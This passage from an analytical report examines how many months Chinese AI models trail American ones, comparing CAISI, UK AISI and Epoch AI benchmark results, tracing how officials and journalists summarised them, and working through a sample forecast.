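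Labs release models at intervals, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. An analyst can measure the lag from the weaker American model, the stronger one, or a trend line fitted through all of them. For Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 got 5.3, 4.4 and 6.1 months, respectively.

### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's own report on V4 Pro implied a much shorter lag, with scores level with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's scores explain most of the difference. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

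| Benchmark | Questions published? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests, averaged | Yes | 98 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 79 | 63 | not scored | 46 |
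| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |

V4 Pro matched or nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the first four benchmarks in the table and trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the last three, which DeepSeek's report did not include. A developer who tested only on benchmarks like the first four could honestly conclude that the two models were about equal.

The mathematics contests were no longer informative because even the small GPT-5.4 mini solved over 90 percent of the problems, which left stronger models little room to do better. On one 30-problem contest, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by 97 percent to 92, a lead of only about one and a half problems.

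Contamination is the other common explanation. Once a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall answers instead of working them out. Testers guard against this with held-out benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished. V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software benchmark and 16 behind on PortBench, the held-out one. Contamination could explain the wider gap, but GPT-5.4 mini shows the same pattern. It scored 73 on the public benchmark and 41 on PortBench, while V4 Pro scored 74 and 44. Unless OpenAI's model was contaminated to the same degree, the gap more likely widened because PortBench is harder and better separates strong models from weaker ones. Contamination also can't explain why V4 Pro fell so far behind on the hacking challenges, since those are public.

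So the choice of tests probably did more than contamination to produce the two-month figure. One could object that CAISI, an agency of one of the competing governments, chose its tests too. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and did not pick them by their results. This rules out the worst kind of cherry-picking, in which testers drop the benchmarks that the rival did well on.

The benchmark set may not have been neutral to begin with. CAISI built two of the three benchmarks with large gaps, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench's questions. CAISI gives each of its five fields equal weight, so abstract reasoning counts for a fifth of the total although only one benchmark in the table measures it. V4 Pro's hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on only some of the tasks. However, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes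 it unlikely that a faulty installation held the model back.

CAISI's eight-month estimate is the better measure of general ability because its test set is broader and includes held-out questions. DeepSeek's two-month estimate may still be about right for a user whose work resembles the tests DeepSeek picked.

### GLM-5.2 and the three boxes

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, a lag of six months, and that its hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, a lag of four months.

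China's apparent two-month gain between April and June may come partly from changes to CAISI's test. CAISI used 16 benchmarks for the April score and 15 for the July score. It dropped abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and added a new hacking benchmark. CAISI could check the effect of these changes by rescoring V4 Pro on the July set and publishing both lags.

The layout of CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment is worth copying. For each topic, separate boxes give CAISI's overall judgment, its test results and what the developer reported. On general ability, Z.ai had described the model's coding as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8". CAISI quotes this in the developer's box and adds that GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's held-out software benchmark. For hacking, security and safeguards, CAISI notes there that Z.ai reported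 nothing. The layout lets readers quickly distinguish the company's claims from the test results, and ODNI asks intelligence analysts for much the same separation.

CAISI also wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. The caution was appropriate, since CAISI had not tested every rival. But CAISI attached no percentage to "probably", and ODNI's directive doesn't bind it because it is not an intelligence agency.

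### Kimi K3 in one week

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and reported that it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks. But scaling01 noticed that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks and none tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long texts.

The British and American testers published their findings a week later, before Moonshot had released the weights. Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only a few hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 "significantly below" the newest American models. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32.2 percent. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. K3 did not reach the most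 serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models reached it in 20 on average.

K3's overall hacking score has an unusually wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone, and the real margin may be wider still. In early July, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. Two weeks later, the same model scored 24 in the joint assessment. The stated error covers chance variation between tasks and runs but not differences in how testers set up a model, which may account for the change.

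The testers also had K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. For a hospital's security staff, the chance of one success matters more than the average number of steps, and K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If it were 10 percent, an attacker who tried twenty times would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once, although the simulation had no defenders to notice the failed attempts.

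### The British lag study

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI, 2026) used two kinds of test to look for the American model that each Chinese model matched.

| Chinese model | 70 short hacking tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Matches Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Matches Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Matches Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

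UK AISI summarised this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for models released between January and September 2025. The range reflects differences between tests and is not a margin of error. It also leaves out the worst result, on the simulated network, where V4 Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and not at the American frontier. Its lag there was therefore more than seven months. UK AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

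The study compares open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. For now the two comparisons are nearly the same, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. That would change if a Chinese lab kept its best model closed, or if an American company released a very strong open-weight one.

In December, UK AISI's follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that Moonshot's October model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. That is a lag of about four months, or five counting to Moonshot's release of the weights in November. The institute judged that the gap "has broadly held".

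The danger can change even when the lag is steady. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, and anyone can now download it. The American frontier had also moved on. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed the institute's hardest network, which neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do, according to Kovacs (2026) in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

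### Seven months on average, or 3 percent

Epoch AI has the longest record. On its index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, scored 145.1 in November 2025, close to the 146.8 scored by OpenAI's o3, which was released nearly seven months earlier. The lag is ten and a half months if counted from OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024, though the released version may have differed from the one announced.

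Epoch also has an index for hacking alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* names GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on that index. The six-to-seven-month gap is somewhat longer than the British figure for K3.1 Pro, a model that Barry's ranking may not include. UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, used outside data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

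The leaderboards give a very different impression. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 10 to 15 percent over the year to spring 2026, 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. China Daily reported that it was about 3 percent by October. The same article cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7 percent in March, when Bloomberg's figure was several times larger. Depending on which figures they compared, readers could conclude that the gap had grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

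The percentage gap between two models depends heavily on the tests used. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 2 points on the mathematics contests, 39 points on the hacking challenges and about 14 points on the average of all nine benchmarks. A leaderboard made up of easy tests will show a gap of a few percent whether the rival is two months or ten months behind.

Individual rankings can mislead in the same way. Bloomberg's analysts noted that GLM-5.2 had topped a global ranking for coding by AI agents, but it scored 42 percent on CAISI's held-out software benchmark, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5. K3.1 Pro was about four months behind in hacking, yet it ranked above GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in October, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Scaling01 regards that index as a fair measure of everyday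 usefulness but not of general ability, and both rankings seem best read that way.

### Errors in each direction

The tests have known weaknesses, and these do not all favour the same side.

| Weakness | Effect on China's measured lag |
|---|---|
| Testers do little to bring out the best in Chinese models | Too long |
| Chinese labs hold back or weaken models before release | Too long |
| Held-out questions reach American companies' models through online services | Possibly too long |
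| System safeguards switched off for American models only | Longer than the lag between models the public can use |
| Kimi K3's hacking ability estimated from one benchmark | Either way |
| Published questions in training data | Probably too short |
| American labs hold back their best models | Too short |

Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until a model does its best. UK AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort to do this for the open-weight models and so probably underestimated them slightly. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent higher in mathematics with Z.ai's recommended prompt than without it. A larger token budget seems to matter less. When UK AISI raised the limit on each hacking task from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, each Chinese model still matched the same American ones.

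OpenAI and Anthropic surround their public models with filters that block dangerous requests. For the tests of GLM-5.2 and K3, the testers used versions of the American models without these filters. They also ran the Chinese models without added filters, since anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. All the models kept any refusals their developers had trained into them, but these hardly affected the Chinese ones. GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks used to check this. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of what each country can build, but it overstates the American lead in what a criminal can use today, because the criminal gets the filtered American model and the unfiltered Chinese one.

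CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on servers it controls, but it reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. Its held-out questions therefore leave its servers only when it tests American models. If a company kept the questions and trained later models on them, the American lead measured on PortBench would be too large. An agreement not to keep the questions would prevent this. The same concern may be why CAISI doesn't use Z.ai's and DeepSeek's online services, though it gives no reason. Avoiding these services makes it hard for CAISI to test Chinese models that are available only online, and one of those could be China's best.

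Released models may not show everything that labs in either country can build. In July 2026 scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had already trained their next models and were delaying them because of the uncertain legal position. If they were, K3 looked closer to the frontier than it was. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that it cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights. If the claim is true, the British tests measured less than Moonshot could have built, and the company's lag in hacking may be under four months.

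### Distillation

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests such training could explain why K3 was strong overall but weak at hacking, since it may have learned mostly from Claude's outputs on general knowledge and programming.

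The timing limits how much Fable 5 can have contributed. Anthropic launched it 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so Moonshot could have used it only in the last stages of training, unless it had access earlier. Older American models could have contributed for much longer. The weakness in hacking did not last. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on the British networks three months later, even though Moonshot says it had removed hacking data. The tests were different, so the comparison is not strict, but it counts against the idea that Moonshot could build such skills only by copying them.

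Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, and scaling01 considered whether large-scale distillation began then. There are other explanations. Followers can see which directions have worked for the leader, and labs can train specifically for well-known public tests. The comparison also used the two Chinese labs that had grown fastest. Scaling01 concluded that distillation accounts for some of the progress, but nobody outside the labs knows how much.

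Test scores remain valid for a model trained by distillation. If K3 can break into a network, the network's owner is at risk wherever K3 learned to do it. But distillation makes the scores a weaker guide to what Moonshot could do alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab is five months behind and would be nine months behind without learning from American models' outputs. Officials warning hospitals should use five months. Officials asking whether the lab could take the lead, or what would happen if American companies blocked the copying, should use a figure nearer nine.

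Analysts can learn something about the second figure when American labs withhold a model. If Chinese labs depend heavily on distillation, their lag should grow in the following months, especially in skills that only the withheld model has. If the lag stays about the same, they are probably making most of the progress themselves.

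## How the estimates reached officials and the public, 2025 and 2026

The American and British testers publish their results with margins of error and notes on what they did not test. Officials, companies and journalists then summarize the results in a sentence or two, and in 2025 and 2026 they often left out these caveats. Whether the summaries made China look stronger or weaker depended largely on who was speaking.

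### The lead that OpenAI reported

In 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, its staff briefed senior American officials, including some on the National Security Council. Katrina Mulligan, who works on the company's ties with the military and intelligence agencies, described the briefing at a conference in June 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). OpenAI told the officials that it estimated its lead over the competition at four to six months. About five months after the briefing, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek said beat OpenAI's on several benchmarks.

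On this account the estimate was right. The release dates also fit the estimate, since OpenAI's model came out in September 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Mulligan said the surprise was that the lab that caught up was Chinese.

OpenAI had estimated its lead over its nearest competitor, whichever lab that was, so the figure is only a minimum for its lead over China. Officials who heard "competition" and thought of Google or Anthropic would have assumed that China was further back, although nothing in the estimate supported that. OpenAI's own staff seem to have made the same assumption. The error was mostly in how people read the estimate, but the briefing made it more likely by giving no separate figure for China. To use invented numbers as an example, OpenAI could have said that the best Chinese lab was six to twelve months behind, with a 20 percent chance of catching up before any American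 lab did.

Mulligan gave this account after the event, and OpenAI, which wants government customers, benefits if its briefings look accurate.

It is less clear what the intelligence agencies had concluded. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article from early 2025, notes that Chinese media had been profiling DeepSeek and its pursuit of general intelligence since 2023. Some Pentagon staff had reportedly used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Yet senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, and the article infers that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research. They may also have written a warning that few officials read. The article concedes that the signs are easier to see in hindsight and that most of the agencies' work is secret.

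### Two official assessments without a number

The Pentagon's annual report on China's military came out just before Christmas 2025. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* quotes its judgment that Chinese progress in 2024 had "narrowed the performance gap" with American models. The quoted passage doesn't give the size of the gap, and the period it covers ended before DeepSeek released R1. When Chinese models trail by months, the gap may have changed by the time a report comes out a year later.

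In its Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and said it aims to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030. The agencies did not estimate how far behind China was or how likely it was to reach that goal, and they gave no confidence level. Their wording fits a lag of two months or two years. They were more precise elsewhere in the document, estimating that ISIS had 12,000 to 18,000 members and that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

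The agencies may have kept their AI figures for the classified version. But anyone who relies on the public text has to get figures elsewhere, and company executives are willing to provide them.

The 2030 date is a goal, though a hurried reader could mistake it for a forecast. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), Gabbard repeated the "most capable competitor" judgment to senators but left out the date. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reported that Gabbard had described a "China-run" extortion operation that used an AI tool. In the opening statement, she blamed "cyber actors" without naming a country. Unless she named China later in the hearing, the reporter added the attribution to China.

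### "The timeline is not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, jointly warned that frontier models would transform both hacking and defence against it, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026) does not mention China, cite evidence or give a probability. Most of it is advice to company leaders, such as patching software faster and replacing systems that no longer get updates.

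Within days, other people had attached three further claims to the warning:

- CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available to the public within the year. The agencies had not mentioned public availability.
- Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said the warning underscored that China was "just months, if not now weeks" from matching American frontier AI.
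- Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported, citing officials it did not name, that the rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the warning. It added that both countries had closed in faster than the intelligence agencies anticipated.

Garbarino attributed the claim about China to what his committee had heard from industry leaders, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding of five governments. The evidence at the time did not support "weeks". CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that had attracted the most attention that June, as four to six months behind.

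The Axios report is more plausible, because British testers later found that open-weight models had become less far behind in hacking. But without knowing what the agencies had expected earlier, readers can't tell whether they had expected eight months and found six, or had expected two years. The agencies may also have underestimated the speed of AI progress everywhere, in which case Chinese models would reach a dangerous level early without gaining on American ones.

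Axios's Japanese example is weak evidence of a closing gap. Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra switches between publicly available models, and the company says it uses American labs' work as interchangeable infrastructure. So Fugu Ultra's performance depends heavily on how good American models are. In the same article, Axios quoted President Trump as saying that "we're beating China by a lot".

### Kimi K3, from panic to reassurance in a week

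Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. That day Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that the model had been available for only hours, that early benchmarks might overstate its performance, and that developers could not yet inspect it.

A day later Axios ran a headline saying China had erased the American lead. Its evidence came mainly from Arena, a site that ranks models by which answers people prefer when they don't know which model wrote them. K3 had come first there in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). The article made weaker claims than the headline. It opened by saying America's "commanding lead" was over, described K3 as level with models that had been at the frontier "just weeks ago", and later said the eight-month cushion "may have collapsed". In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi called the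 headline wrong and quoted the reply "No it didn't" from the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

Several people quickly used K3 to support arguments they already held. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, reported that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy, while the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned a trillion dollars of American spending on AI. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", partly because of a new model from Alibaba. The article disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper. Chow also quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who doubted that anybody "truly knows what's going on".

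On 23 July CAISI and UK AISI published their test of K3. They called it preliminary, and it covered only hacking. Shen kept that limit in the headline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, cited the test as proof that American models still led. According to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, backed Lutnick and wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop.

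Lutnick and Sacks were probably right that American models led, since K3 was also about five months behind on Epoch AI's broader index. But a hacking test could not establish an overall lead. Their reassuring message also left out findings by UK AISI and CAISI that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. Sacks added that the American lead was larger if models still inside the labs were counted, but that compares unreleased American models with released Chinese ones.

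Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations soon told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that the joint assessment had concluded K3 was "likely closer to six months behind" in hacking. The text of the assessment gives no lag in months. McGuire may have read one off its chart, which plots K3 against the American trend, but K3's score there has an unusually wide margin of error. Six months is plausible, and McGuire said "likely" and limited the claim to hacking, but listeners would think two governments had endorsed the figure.

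By mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It fell because American companies had released new models. A claim that the gap has closed therefore needs a date, as does an estimate of the gap in months.

| Source | What it supported | What people took from it | What changed | Effect on China's apparent strength |
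|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI briefing, 2024 | OpenAI led its nearest competitor by four to six months | China was probably further back | A minimum became a larger lead over China | Too weak |
| Five Eyes warning, June 2026 | AI would transform hacking within months | China was months or weeks from matching American AI | The subject | Too strong |
| K3's first rankings, July 2026 | K3 led in one kind of coding | China had erased the American lead | Lost the early date, the narrow test and "may" | Too strong |
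| K3 hacking test, July 2026 | K3 was well behind in hacking, on preliminary tests | American models led overall, so there was no need to panic | Lost the scope, "preliminary" and K3's successful attack | Too weak in hacking |

In 2002 officials dropped the caveats themselves, but the K3 hacking test is the only one of these four cases where they clearly did so. Headline writers, a congressman and people who heard OpenAI's briefing made the other changes. This time the original documents, except for OpenAI's briefing, were public within days, so anyone could check the claims against them.

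### One figure, several policies

Most people who stated a gap in 2026 put it at around six months, but they drew different conclusions from it.

| Speaker | Stated gap | Argued for | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, White House adviser | Six to nine months (June) | Lighter regulation | Invests in AI |
| Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic | Six to nine months, or about 18 without distillation | Export controls and action against distillation | Anthropic competes with Chinese labs |
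| Sasha Baker, OpenAI | About six months | Shared ways of testing models | OpenAI competes with Chinese labs and sells to governments |
| Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations | Six to eight months | Cutting China off from American chips | No obvious commercial one |
| Jake Sullivan, former national security adviser | About six months | Safety rules alongside competition | Served in an administration that tightened chip controls |
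| Ro Khanna, House Democrat | Three to six months | A permanent head for CAISI, and more published tests | Opposes the administration |

Sacks's June figure comes from Axios. Chhabra's and Baker's come from the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, and Sullivan's comes from The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Axios reported that before K3, similar estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lag had also reassured American AI leaders and policymakers.

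Agreement among these speakers is weaker evidence than it looks. Sullivan, Chhabra and Baker all worked on President Biden's National Security Council, and only Khanna, among those in the table, named a source for the overall gap. The speakers may be repeating one another or relying on the same few published tests. At the Harvard event, Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American competitiveness, agreed that America was ahead on frontier models but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". Sullivan said China's effective share of chips was closer to 40 percent once smuggling and remote access are included. ChinaTalk's estimate, which includes both, was about 14 percent of the world's AI compute, though Sullivan may have meant a share of something else.

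Sacks used opposite readings of K3 to argue for the same policy, light regulation. On 17 July he called the model "concerning" and warned that excessive rules were "how you lose the AI race", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). About a week later he wrote that American models were still ahead and that light regulation was working. Both claims could be true if light regulation created a lead that heavier rules would destroy. But if K3 supports the policy whether it is close behind American models or far behind them, its test scores do not justify the policy.

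Officials could choose more easily if they had an estimate of how much each policy would change the lag. Suppose a government approval process delayed every American release by one month. A six-month lead in released models would shrink by at most a month, and probably by less, because Chinese labs that learn from American models would also have to wait. Chhabra offered an estimate of this kind. His two figures imply that distillation saves Chinese labs roughly nine to twelve months, a large claim for which he gave no evidence on the podcast. Baker thought that China would have very capable models even without distillation.

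Officials can also shape the public estimate by deciding which tests to publish. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) asked about press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments. He also complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on Chinese propaganda in models and had no permanent director, after one was removed within four days and the next resigned within three months. If the press reports are true, the published evaluations may be skewed, and outsiders can't tell in which direction.

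The newest official figure, from UK AISI in December, covers only hacking and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about four months behind. Several of these speakers gave a similar figure for AI in general, but a hacking estimate can't confirm a claim about models' overall ability.

### How Chinese officials describe American AI

Chinese officials also treat American models as a danger. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, published an article that named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to find and "weaponize" software flaws. Chen warned that some countries and groups could now carry out complex hacking tasks, according to ABC News. American officials have used stronger language. McGuire recalled that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared AI to "digital nuclear weapons" in June.

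Chen's claim about capability is sound, since American models had taken over simulated company networks in British tests. But as reported, he gave no probability that anyone would use them against China and no estimate of how far China's own models trail. A month later China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that the performance gap was only about 3 percent. A Chinese reader could therefore learn from official sources that American AI was a serious threat and that China had nearly caught up. Americans had heard similar claims about Chinese AI that summer.

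## Writing the estimate: a worked example on China's lag

Most public claims about China's lag in 2026 gave a number of months without the test, date or range, though all of these fit on one page. This example forecasts how far China's best model will trail the American frontier at the end of 2027, as an analyst might write it in late December 2026. The past lags and test scores are real, but the adjustments, ranges and probabilities only illustrate the method and are not an actual forecast.

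### A question that someone can score

The analyst asks how many months the best released Chinese model will trail American models on 31 December 2027, as measured by Epoch AI's capabilities index. The lag runs from the day an American company first released a model that scored at least as high to the day the Chinese model came out. A model counts as released if anyone can download it or use it online, so limited previews such as Mythos Preview don't count. Epoch AI's index suits the question because its record of lags goes back to 2023.

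The analyst must also name the version of the index. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index was 18 points behind the leader on 8 December, compared with 4 points in January. Between those dates, the testers raised the weight of unpublished questions to 60 percent and of complex agent tasks to 55 percent. Some of the widening was real, since in little more than a month the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which took the gap from 12 points to 18. But the earlier rise from 4 to 12 mixes American progress with a change of test, so a forecast made in January could not have been scored fairly. The analyst should therefore specify the December 2026 version and have testers run the 2027 models on it.

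### From past lags to a range

Past lags on Epoch AI's index average 7 months and range from 4 to 14. The analyst therefore starts with a median of 7 months and an 80 percent interval (a range that should contain the true value eight times in ten) of 3 to 11 months. The interval starts below the shortest lag on record because the record covers only three years and analysts tend to make their ranges too narrow.

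The analyst then adjusts the estimate for compute, researchers and recent releases. Past lags already reflect China's shortage of chips and its supply of researchers, so each adjustment should cover only what has changed since. Otherwise the analyst will count the same factors twice.

Compute may matter more as AI does more of the research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's advantage in AI compute at about 9 to 1. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast. If American labs sped up that much at the start of 2027 while Chinese labs kept the pace that both have kept so far, the Chinese labs would need seven months to reach the American frontier of December 2026. In the remaining five months, they would make the progress that American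 labs had made in the first 5 / 1.9, or 2.6, months of 2027. The lag at the end of the year would be 12 − 2.6, or 9.4 months, which is 2.4 months longer than at the start.

The full increase is unlikely, because much of the American advantage is old. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The analyst adds one month, with a range of −1 to +3 months.

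The analyst makes no adjustment for researchers, because China's pool grows slowly and past lags already reflect most of it. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points out that America has three leading companies while China has a changing group of dozens. Having more labs helps China, since only its best model counts. If each of twelve labs had an independent 5 percent chance of producing an exceptional model, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 46 percent. But the labs depend on the same scarce chips, so their chances aren't independent. China also had many labs before 2026, so past lags already reflect some of this advantage.

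Recent evidence is mixed. In May Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, and in July scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release also cost OpenAI weeks to months, and such delays shorten China's lag without any Chinese progress. The December ranking suggests a longer lag, as does Ahmed's report that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The analyst subtracts one month from the estimate.

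| Step | Middle value (months) | 80 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Past lags, 2023 to 2025 | 7 | 3 to 11 |
| Compute | +1 | −1 to +3 |
| Researchers | 0 | −1 to +1 |
| Releases in 2026 | −1 | −3 to +1 |
| Combined | 7 | 2 to 12 |

The middle values add up to 7 months. If the four errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the analyst combines the ranges by squaring their half-widths (4, 2, 1 and 2), adding the squares to get 25, and taking the square root, which gives a combined half-width of 5 months. Adding the four low ends instead would give −2, a Chinese lead of two months. The chance of a lead that large or larger is about 1 percent.

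The errors may not be independent, since weak enforcement could let both chips and model outputs through. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would widen to roughly 0 to 14 months.

### The finished page

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | How many months will the best released Chinese model trail on Epoch AI's index (December 2026 version) on 31 December 2027? |
| Estimate | Median 7 months, 80 percent interval 2 to 12. |
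| Confidence | Low, because the record covers three years and evidence on smuggled and rented chips is thin. |
| Key assumptions | American companies release models as fast as in 2026. If they hold each one back for three months, the median is 5. Chinese labs keep learning from American models' outputs. If they cannot, the median is 9. |
| Would shorten the lag | Two Chinese models trail by four months or less before July 2027 (median falls to 5). |
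| Would lengthen the lag | No Chinese model matches the 160 points of Anthropic's Fable 5 by 9 June 2027, a year after its release (median rises to 11). |
| Dissents | One reviewer: median 3, because Chinese labs are getting much more from each chip. Another: median 11, because AI is speeding up American research. |
| Planning case, separate from the estimate | A lag of three months or less. Very unlikely, about 15 percent. The dissenting reviewers say 50 and 2 percent. |
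| Change since last time | None. This is the first estimate on this question. |
| Scoring date | 31 January 2028, by staff who did not write the estimate. |

Officials will get some evidence before 2028. On scaling01's trend line, a Chinese model would reach 161 points, about Fable 5's score, around 7 March 2027, with a 90 percent band from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. The March date would mean a lag of about nine months at that level, in the upper half of the interval.

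Dissents are useful only if the dissenters commit to figures. In July 2026 thezvi judged Kimi K3 to be at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, which anyone could later compare with test results. Ryan Fedasiuk published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, but nobody can score that claim as it stands. Forecasters can also name the scoring date in advance. The State of AI Report, an annual review, published a prediction about Chinese models taking first place on a public leaderboard and announced that its October 2026 edition would grade it.

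The estimate also has to explain the lag to people who defend hospitals or power stations. If China is seven months behind in December 2027, its best models match the American frontier of about May 2027. On the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra argued that a steady gap becomes more worrying once the follower's models cross dangerous thresholds. Thezvi added that "the months are denser now", so the lag can get shorter while the difference in capability grows.

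Officials deciding whether American labs should slow down need to estimate what the gap would be if the labs did. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue for this in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, and for separating what Chinese labs build themselves from what they get through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The key assumptions in the example are a start, but a serious estimate for this purpose would need a separate range for each policy.

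### Should the worst case rule?

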